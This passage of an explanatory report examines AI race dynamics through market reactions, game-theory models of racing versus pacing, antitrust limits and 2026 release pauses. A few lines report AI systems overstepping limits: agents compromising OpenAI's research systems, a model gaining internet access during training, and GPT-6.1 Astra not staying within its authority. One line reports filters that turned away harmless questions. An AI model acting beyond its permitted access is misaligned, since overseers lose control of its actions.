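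Growth also makes the commitments smaller relative to revenue. The $417 billion equals almost 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026, about six at the pace of the third quarter, and about three if revenue doubled again. Growth was already slowing, from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and Anthropic told investors that it did not expect revenue to keep growing "at comparable rates", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Merchant and the AI Now Institute were therefore too hasty if they meant that there was little business behind the promise. They have a stronger case that the promise lets companies take on obligations that their present business could not support.

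### Do share prices reward being first?

If investors strongly rewarded the leader, a developer's value should jump when it takes the lead and drop when it falls behind. Hardly anyone has been able to test this directly, because OpenAI is still private, Anthropic was too until November 2026, and Google's shares reflect its search business as well as Gemini. Researchers have instead studied how other prices move when a new model comes out.

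*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measured how closely the shares of public companies followed the growth of AI use on OpenRouter. In the five days around a release by a frontier developer, the shares that followed this growth most closely did 1.7% better than those that followed it least. When the study adjusted for other known patterns in share returns, the gap fell to 0.9% and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. Releases by other developers had smaller effects.

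So investors do treat a frontier release as news. But the gains Borri and colleagues found went to companies in many industries, with retail among the most exposed, and could reflect the prospect of using AI more than of selling it. They also compared frontier developers with the rest, so their results don't show whether it matters which frontier developer releases first.

Bond prices offer even less support for the idea that leading the race brings a reward. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) looked at 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, yields on long-term US government bonds fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about as much for open ones. He found no meaningful link between these changes and how close a model was to the frontier. But bond yields mostly reflect expectations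 about the whole economy, so a large reward for one developer might not show up in them. Björkegren also looked at shares in American technology companies, but the results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

The most direct comparison is Taboga's study of two Chinese releases, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. He compared closing prices shortly before and after the market reacted to each. For Anthropic and OpenAI, he used the prices of futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, which let traders bet on the companies' value before any stock market listing. These contracts may have few traders, so their prices are less reliable than share prices.

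| | DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |

Taboga thinks investors sold Nvidia in 2025 because of what DeepSeek said about its costs. The company put the computing cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while outside estimates for GPT-4 were around $79 million. The worry was that if everyone could train that cheaply, the world would need fewer chips. That worry was about the spending plans, and it is weak evidence of who was ahead. It proved wrong, at least over the next year, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion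 to $82 billion.

Investors seem to have rewarded Moonshot for moving ahead with Kimi K3 and punished the companies it passed. The model's price was not far below that of the best American models, so it gave no reason to expect a collapse in demand for chips. The heaviest share-price losses were at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model until then. Zhipu's shares fell by a third, even though Kimi K3 cost 3.4 times as much as GLM-5.2 to run on the same set of tests. Moonshot, meanwhile, was reportedly seeking a listing at about $30 billion, roughly a hundred times its recurring revenue.

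Taboga warns against reading the figures as effects of the two models. Both windows overlapped with earnings season, when companies publish results. The second also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and a renewed escalation of the US-Iran war. Because other news could have pushed prices in either direction, he says the price falls can't even be treated as upper limits on the models' effects.

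His preferred explanation is that Zhipu and MiniMax had little to sell besides their models. Shares in Alibaba, which also has shops, cloud services and a large customer base, barely moved. In July, however, Anthropic's futures fell less than Alphabet's shares, even though Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from AI and so, by his reasoning, should be more exposed than Google when a rival catches up. Anthropic may have had customers whom Kimi K3 could not easily take, or its futures may have been a poor guide to its value.

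## Can belief in a race make firms race?

A developer deciding whether to slow down has to guess what its rivals will do, because it can't see their plans. If it expects them to speed up, it may speed up too. Economists use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, to work out when such a guess is enough to start a race.

### Two firms that must guess

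Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to race or pace, without seeing the other's decision. If both pace, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, they spend more and take more risks without either getting ahead, so each gets 2. A firm that paces alone loses customers to its rival and gets 1. The table shows one firm's payoffs, with two possible values for racing alone.

| What the firm does | Rival paces | Rival races |
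|---|---|---|
| Paces | 3 | 1 |
| Races, if a lone winner gains a lot | 4 | 2 |
| Races, if shared danger reduces that gain | 2.5 | 2 |

If a firm gets 4 by racing while its rival paces, racing is better whatever the rival does. The firm gets 4 instead of 3 when the rival paces, and 2 instead of 1 when the rival races. Both firms therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Talk of a race doesn't change the outcome, because each firm would race even if it were certain that its rival would pace.

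Now suppose a firm that races ahead alone might cause a disaster that would hurt it too, and this danger cuts its payoff from 4 to 2.5. Each firm then does best by matching its rival. "Both pace" and "both race" are each an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone.

Which outcome the firms end up in depends on what each expects the other to do. If a firm thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing earns it 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 2*p*. Racing earns it 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Pacing is better only if *p* is more than two thirds.

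A story can therefore start a race. If both firms are 75% confident that the other will pace, pacing is worth 2.5 and racing about 2.4, so both pace. If they then hear that everyone in the industry is speeding up, and their confidence falls to 60%, pacing is worth 2.2 and racing 2.3, so both race. Their technology and customers haven't changed, and the story may have been false when they heard it, but each firm can now see the other racing.

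A firm can have reason to race without believing there is a race. An executive who thinks talk of a race is nonsense, but sees a 40% chance that a competitor believes it, should race too.

The story can also change what a firm expects to win. If the payoff from racing alone is *x*, a firm will pace only if it is more than 1/(4 − *x*) confident that its rival will too. That threshold is 67% when *x* is 2.5 and 83% when *x* is 2.8. Once *x* reaches 3, no level of confidence is enough. Exaggerating the winner's gains may therefore do more lasting damage than exaggerating rivals' speed, because a rival can correct a false rumour about its own plans but can't reassure a firm that would race whatever the rival did.

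A race that started with a false rumour can continue even after everyone knows the rumour was false, because the payoff of a firm that slowed down alone would drop from 2 to 1. Promises to slow down don't help much, because a firm that intends to race would make them too. It gets 2.5 if its promise persuades the rival to slow down and 2 if it doesn't. Actions that set a firm back, like Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, are more convincing.

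These payoffs are invented, and only their order affects which choices are equilibria. The same dispute about the order arises when the racers are countries. People who want their country to race rank the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, according to *Against racing to AGI* by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who object that racing also endangers the country that does it and makes its opponents more likely to race.

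### Why a bigger disaster may not stop the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that firms in a race to AGI deploy early as if the risk of catastrophe did not exist, however large it is. The catastrophe would strike every firm, including one that held back, so it cancels out when a firm compares its options. According to the paper, this is why the standard advice of investment theory, to wait before making an expensive decision that can't be reversed, fails in such a race.

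The two-firm prisoner's dilemma shows how far this reasoning goes if a disaster subtracts 10 from both firms' payoffs whenever at least one of them races. Against a rival that races, a firm gets −8 by racing and −9 by pacing. Racing is still better by one point, however large the disaster, because the firm suffers the same loss either way. But against a rival that paces, a firm gets −6 by racing and 3 by pacing. A firm therefore prefers to pace if it is more than 10% confident that its rival will too. In this game, the size of the disaster is irrelevant only to a firm that is certain its rival will race.

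A similar logic can keep firms racing toward AGI even when its expected value is negative. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race despite the negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether it took part or not, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

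That would explain how an executive can sincerely warn of catastrophe while investing billions in AI. It would also give firms a selfish reason to ask for common rules, which reduce the pressure to neglect safety. In the model, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but in a market below the critical size it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of the extra on safety. The researchers therefore see some merit in having fewer, better-funded developers, though a regulator worried about monopoly would want the opposite. Their case for consolidation assumes that coming first is enormously valuable.

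### When knowing about rivals makes things worse

The technical report *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) found that accurate information about rivals can encourage a race, even if false beliefs can also start one.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

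The race narrative matters here because it can raise enmity, which is how much each team fears the other's success. Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, except that each lies somewhere between 0 and 1. If enmity is 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity is 0.5, both choose complete safety. Two laboratories with identical skills could therefore be safe or very dangerous depending on their enmity.

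When capability ranges from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if the teams know no one's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if they know everyone's. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to sacrifice safety to stay in front. If it leads by 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Without that knowledge, neither team can tell whether a small cut in safety would help it win.

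As an exception, when enmity is low and capability matters little, the risk is lower if teams know both capabilities than if each knows only its own. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67% rather than 78%. Knowing neither capability is still safest, at 50%, but real developers can hardly choose that, since they test their own models and can buy access to their competitors'.

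### Why secrecy can make pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reached a different conclusion about information two weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing. They modelled two firms that choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the more capable AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

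What the firms do depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety:

- If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. Either firm would earn more by racing, whatever its rival did.
- If the danger is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the firms' expectations of each other decide which occurs.
- If the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium but constant racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

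Fudenberg and Koh also give the boundaries between these cases. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. Permanent joint pacing becomes possible once the danger reaches (1 − *g*)(α − β), and constant racing stops being an equilibrium above (1 − *g*)α. When β is larger, a firm loses more profit when its rival advances, and the outcome depends on trust over a wider range of danger levels between these two boundaries.

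In one of their examples, *g* is a half, α is 2 and β is 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is between them at 0.9. Two level firms that pace together each earn 0.40 per unit of starting profit, compared with about 0.34 if they race. But a firm with a small lead that tries slowing down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396, which is 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing at once. That loss is enough to prevent the firms from pacing together, even though they would each gain 16% by doing so.

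Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster and firms are more patient. Faster safety research lets firms that pace move faster, so they have less to gain from a race, even though it also makes racing less dangerous.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm can get ahead before its rival notices. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed and a firm can hide its progress for six months. By racing in secret, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then starts racing. When the danger is intermediate, pacing survives only if the delay before discovery is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for the evaluators Amodei proposed placing inside the companies, who could reveal progress before release.

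Armstrong and colleagues disagree with Fudenberg and Koh about the effect of information mainly because Armstrong's teams choose only once. A team that learns a rival is close behind can only cut its own safety, because it has no chance to see whether the rival holds back and then respond. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting, so each can slow down for as long as the other does and speed up if the other cheats. The information is also different. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms benefit from learning whether a rival has broken the pattern of pacing.

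Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single contest that one team wins for good, whereas both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep earning money. The AI industry today looks more like the second case, but it could come to resemble the first if one developer pulled permanently ahead. An evaluator might avoid both problems by confirming that a developer is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how close its rivals are.

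Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how great the danger is. Real executives disagree about it, and one who thinks the danger is low may race even if he fully trusts his competitors.

### 18 months or 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares racing with pacing during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. If they race, each uses 50%, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow the common rule that is best for the three companies together, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

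That rule is extreme because it cuts the research share to 0.06%. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7%, the period would last 30 months, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

The developers go faster than the common rule for two reasons. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, and each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, since the rest falls on its two rivals. The common rule suits the companies but doesn't account for danger to the public, so society might want something slower still.

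How much of the gap each force explains depends on which one Gan removes first. If the contest goes first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, and the common rule then lowers it to 6%, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the gap. If each developer first has to count all the danger it creates, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, which leaves 39% of the gap for the contest. The two forces strengthen each other because a developer that ignores most of the danger will take greater risks for the same prize. Gan repeats the calculation with a lower chance of catastrophe.

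| Share of the gap that the contest explains | If racing brings a 75% chance of catastrophe | If racing brings a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

None of these figures measures the real AI industry. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the pro-pause AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes that choice rational. No level does so if the takeoff period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, or if the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of that chance of 5% to 10%, but they did not cover a full-speed takeoff, which Gan expects to be more dangerous.

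The model still helps show how much a mistaken belief could matter. In the main version, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. If the contest were half as decisive, a one-year lead would multiply those odds by about 1.6, and the developers would spend 8% of their computing power on research and take 29 months to finish. Real developers have to guess how decisive the contest is, which Gan's model assumes they know. If they believed the multiplier was 2.5 when it was really 1.6, they would finish 11 months too early even by their own standards, and raise the chance of catastrophe from 49% to 75%.

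A developer that slows down alone achieves only part of what a common rule would. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and near the starting point a small cut by one developer has no effect on the others.

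Gan finds that complete openness would slow developers to the pace they would keep under the common rule. If every developer published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its work added. This requires much more than releasing a model's weights. Developers that publish late or keep some findings private would still have a reason to race. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, which could read the published findings too.

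### Racing in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took the player forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but increased their risk of a setback, which applied only to players who won or tied. That risk was proportional to the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who played unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one.

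Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured separately, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so. Their odds of playing unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. This fits the idea that expectations can encourage racing, since a player could reasonably use a rival's last move to predict its next one. Because the researchers found the pattern only after their planned tests had failed, a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

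The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, those further ahead were less likely to play unsafe next, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses (*p* = 0.048, versus 0.113 in the other). For players who had just played unsafe themselves, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to play unsafe again.

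Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. In their reference case, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 10% was to always play unsafe. At 60%, it was to start unsafe and then react to the rival, and at 90%, to start safe and then react. The simulation best matched the actual participants when it included a lot of random behaviour and only a weak tendency for successful strategies to spread, so people were much less consistent than these results suggest.

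Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but their experiment didn't vary it. Every pair competed under the same rules, and no comparison group played without a rival or without being told about a race. A setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas the economic models assume shared disasters. A company with a board, lawyers and a safety team may behave differently from a volunteer playing a few rounds.

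### Does competition law stop firms slowing down together?

If firms race because they don't trust one another, they could try to agree to slow down. Competition (antitrust) law restricts such agreements between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses several ways cooperation between AI developers might break this law, including restricting output, dividing up the market and sharing commercially sensitive information. A joint slowdown looks most like a restriction of output, because customers would wait longer for better products. Joint safety tests and warnings about accidents are easier to defend, since each developer can still release its models when it likes.

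American law does allow some cooperation. Until 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission recognised in joint guidelines that competitors sometimes need to work together and that consumers can benefit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which qualifying research ventures and standard-setting are judged by a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition.

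It is unclear whether a pause would pass that test. Felstead says one useful form of cooperation is an agreement to pause when a model crosses a set danger threshold. Such an agreement would probably be easier to justify than a general promise to release fewer models, because it is tied to a particular danger and ends when the developers have dealt with it. Gan would also treat standards for the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. In practice the two are hard to separate, because slower research means later products.

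Legal uncertainty can prevent cooperation even if a court would have allowed it. Felstead notes that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers, and that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what safety coordination the law permits. The uncertainty is also a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to slow down. Altman has said that developers needn't wait for an exemption. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, although Gan notes that even this may raise antitrust concerns.

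The openness that Fudenberg and Koh recommend could cause legal trouble too. Two developers that privately exchanged training schedules might find it easier to pace development, and also to avoid competing for customers. It would probably be safer for independent evaluators to publish their findings or report to a regulator.

Competition law is less of an obstacle when a developer slows down alone, as Anthropic did, because the developer has made no agreement with its rivals. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would also make a private agreement unnecessary. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down would fail even if it were legal, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

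## Does competition decide when models are released?

Competition seems to influence when models are released, but not to decide it alone. OpenAI appears to have hurried its launch of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 in response to a rival. But if competition alone decided release dates, developers would almost never hold back a model they could sell, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all held models back or paused training for safety or security reasons.

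### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025 and put it into its search engine the same day. On December 1, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff the "code red" memo, calling this "a critical time for ChatGPT". *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he also wrote that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week and that the model had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Press reports based on unnamed sources said that OpenAI had moved the date up and that some of its staff had wanted more time.

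OpenAI denied that it had rushed. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said the company had been building the model for "many months" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Outside customers, including the legal AI company Harvey, had been testing it for several weeks. If that timeline is right, the model existed before Altman sent his memo.

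Most of what both sides said could be true. OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.2 from nothing in the three weeks after Gemini 3 appeared, but managers can change a launch date quickly. Simo gave evidence about when the work began, while the press reported on when it stopped. The two accounts conflict only on why OpenAI chose that particular week, and an outsider could not settle that without seeing the date OpenAI had planned before Gemini 3 came out. Staff who asked for more time may have wanted to make the model better rather than safer.

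During the code red, Altman told staff to delay work on autonomous agents and advertising while they concentrated on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). On the day GPT-5.2 came out, OpenAI also said that its "adult mode", promised for December, would be delayed until early 2026. It was still working out how to identify teenagers without mistaking adults for them, Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* reports. OpenAI therefore postponed a product whose safeguards weren't ready even though it felt threatened by Google, but it risked less by doing so because adult mode was not its answer to Gemini.

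OpenAI had reasons to feel threatened. It was counting on raising another $100 billion, and Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October. In the week before the memo, Altman warned staff to expect "rough vibes". But around the time GPT-5.2 launched, he said that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT's figures less than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red by January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Customers had barely had time to try GPT-5.2, so it can't explain why the early loss was small.

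Altman had to decide how to respond to Gemini 3 before he knew how many users it would take. He therefore acted on the loss he expected, which seems to have been larger than the loss that followed. Fear of a rival can bring a launch forward in this way even when most customers are loyal. But his later statement is weak evidence that the danger was small, because three weeks is a short time for people to change their habits, and a chief executive seeking investors would rather not report that users are leaving.

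The "code red" was also less exceptional than the phrase suggests. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared several code reds before, each time to get staff to set aside less important work and focus on one goal (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). The memo shows that Google's progress changed OpenAI's priorities, but it is weaker evidence that Altman thought the company was in danger.

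### What Google lost by waiting

Google had been in the opposite position three years earlier. It had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and many people considered it the leader in AI research. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google declared its own code red, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned about the future of its search business.

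Pichai said in 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later. "It still had a lot of issues at that time," he said, and people would not have accepted such a product from Google. He was speaking with hindsight, and his explanation flatters a company that came second. Still, his account shows why two companies with similar technology may choose different release dates, since a mistake that users would forgive in a start-up's experiment could damage a search engine that billions of people trust.

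Coming second hurt Google but did not ruin it. In late 2025 ChatGPT still had many more users, with 800 million a week to Gemini's 650 million a month. The gap is wider than these figures suggest, because a monthly count includes people who visit only once or twice. By then, though, Google had a model good enough to alarm OpenAI. It also had profits from search to pay for three years of catching up, which a start-up would not have had.

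Google's experience may have taught other executives that cautious companies lose markets. They could draw a milder lesson, because the delay Pichai described was only a few months, and Google's products still had embarrassing faults after it joined the race, including AI search summaries that included advice to eat glue and rocks. Extra months at the start might have helped only if Google had used them to fix such problems.

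### Reaction or coincidence?

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The shared date may reflect competition, but both models had to be trained and tested beforehand. At most, one company could have moved its release by days or weeks after learning of the other's plans.

Some release dates will also coincide by chance when companies release so many models. Suppose two developers each launch 12 models a year, on working days picked at random. The chance that they share at least one date is about 45%. If both avoid Mondays and Fridays, the chance rises to about 65%. Five such developers releasing on random working days would share nearly six dates a year on average, counting each of the ten pairs separately.

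The American launches after Kimi K3 look more like a response. Moonshot AI released its model on July 16, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days later. Opus 5 overtook Kimi K3 to lead the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests of ability. Google also released new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Taboga mentions speculation that American developers keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor advances. He writes that the sequence fits this idea but that no public evidence confirms it.

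Anthropic may not have been responding to an emergency. Kimi K3 had entered the index in third place, behind Anthropic's own Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests in the Opus 5 system card would also have been hard to fit into eight days, so Anthropic must have been preparing the launch before Kimi K3 came out, though it could still have hurried the last stage.

If developers do keep models in reserve, their rivals strongly influence release dates, but competition is then a poor excuse for short tests, because developers have time to test a model further while they wait for the right moment to release it.

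There does not seem to be a published statistical study of whether AI developers time their launches in response to one another. Counting how often one launch follows another would not be enough, because a shared cause, such as new chips, could also lead developers to launch around the same time. A better test would check whether a developer is more likely to release something soon after a rival takes the lead than after a rival releases a minor model. That difference should appear if developers react to competition, and there is no obvious reason a shared cause would produce it.

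Suppose a developer released a model within two weeks of 8 out of 17 rival launches that took the lead (47%), and within two weeks of 12 out of 40 minor ones (30%). A difference at least this large would arise by chance more than one time in five, so it would be weak evidence that the developer was reacting to its rivals. Real data are similarly scarce, as Epoch AI counted only 17 changes of leader after GPT-4 lost first place. The researcher would also have to allow for the time since the developer's last launch, because a company that is due to release a model will often do so whatever its rivals have done. A developer that hears of a rival's plans may also launch the day before, which a study of only the days afterwards would miss.

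Internal calendars would be much better evidence. They would show the planned release date, when it changed and what had happened just before. The time between a model's final version and its release would help too. If that time regularly shrank when a rival had just taken the lead, competition would be the likely cause, even if every launch had been months in preparation. Lawsuits have already made emails about OpenAI's founding public, and they may eventually reveal launch schedules.

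### What developers held back in 2026

Companies have also withheld models they could have sold and stopped some training, which is evidence for the opposite view. The table includes the delay to Anthropic's next model.

| What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to Claude Mythos-class models (Anthropic) | About two months, April to June 9 | Dangerous cyber skills and unfinished safeguards | Run rate rose from $30 billion in April to over $47 billion in May |
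| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | From June 12, probably until mid-July at the latest | A US government order | Growth slowed in the third quarter, for several possible reasons |
| Reinforcement learning on models for release (OpenAI) | Two weeks in summer, and until August 28 for the largest run | The Hugging Face attack and the cyber abilities of Astra | OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3 |
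| Muse (Meta) | No confirmed length | Safety and security concerns | No separate revenue figures |
| Training of the most capable models (OpenAI) | 11 days, to October 1 | A model had gained limited internet access | Training resumed without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Permanently, with a successor nearly two months later | It did not reliably stay within its authority | Run rate of about $50 billion in November, nearly 20% below target |
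| Pretraining of the next model (Anthropic) | At least six weeks, November to January | Pacing, so that safety work keeps up | Shares up about 8% the next morning |

#### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and called it a "step change" in capabilities. It gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to help security professionals strengthen their defences before attackers had similar tools. Fortune (2026) reported that partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. In Anthropic's own tests, the model scored well above competitors' models, so the company had less to lose by waiting than a developer that was trying to catch up.

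*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains why giving defenders a model first may help. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If both get a better model at the same time, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete.

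In a simplified version of their model, suppose each step succeeds in a quarter of attempts with the old AI model and in half with the new one, while shipping a finished patch takes one round and always works. With the old model, the attacker needs 8 rounds on average and the defender 13. If both have the new model, they need 4 and 7, so the attacker still finishes first. If only the defender has it, the defender needs 7 and the attacker 8, so the defender finishes first. Mozilla used this kind of head start to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview before the public could use the model.

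In the full model, the developer weighs the benefit to defenders against its own loss from a later release, and does best by giving defenders early access for a limited time. The numbers are uncertain because Landolt and colleagues asked a panel of language models to estimate how capable AI is at each step. Their model also includes only one developer. In a competitive market, a rival could end the defenders' head start at any time by selling an equally capable AI model to everyone.

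Anthropic ended the restriction on June 9 by releasing Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but includes filters for dangerous requests. The company had said in April that wider access would depend on its safeguards, and Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that it was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in them. The filters were "deliberately more conservative" at first, so they would send some harmless scientific or security questions to the older Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That made Fable 5 less useful for some customers paying twice the price of an Opus model.

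The release date also suited Anthropic commercially. The company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the week before, and The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* describes the timing as "carefully calibrated for maximum commercial impact". That is an inference from the dates, and better safeguards could have been ready that same week by coincidence. Still, it is hard to be sure that safety alone decided the release date.

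Three days later Anthropic had to take both models offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, Fortune (2026) reported. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a method that worked in general, according to Quartz. Fable 5 was probably on sale again by mid-July, since Taboga lists its price and speed among those of Kimi K3's competitors at the time of K3's release.

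This suspension is useful evidence because Anthropic did not choose when it happened. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus listed lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation among the possible results of government action. The ideal study would follow individual customers through those weeks to see whether they went back to Opus, moved to OpenAI or waited. It would still tell us more about unreliable developers than slow ones, because a customer may forgive a late product more easily than one that disappears three days after its launch.

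#### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI's summer slowdown began on July 20, when it shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). The next day, staff reviewed research jobs one by one and allowed some to resume under tighter controls.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. At that point, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs involving its forthcoming Astra model had not yet moved to safer systems. OpenAI later said that it restarted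 the largest run on August 28. The delay was therefore longer than two weeks for some projects and shorter for others, and OpenAI has said that the pause did not halt all research.

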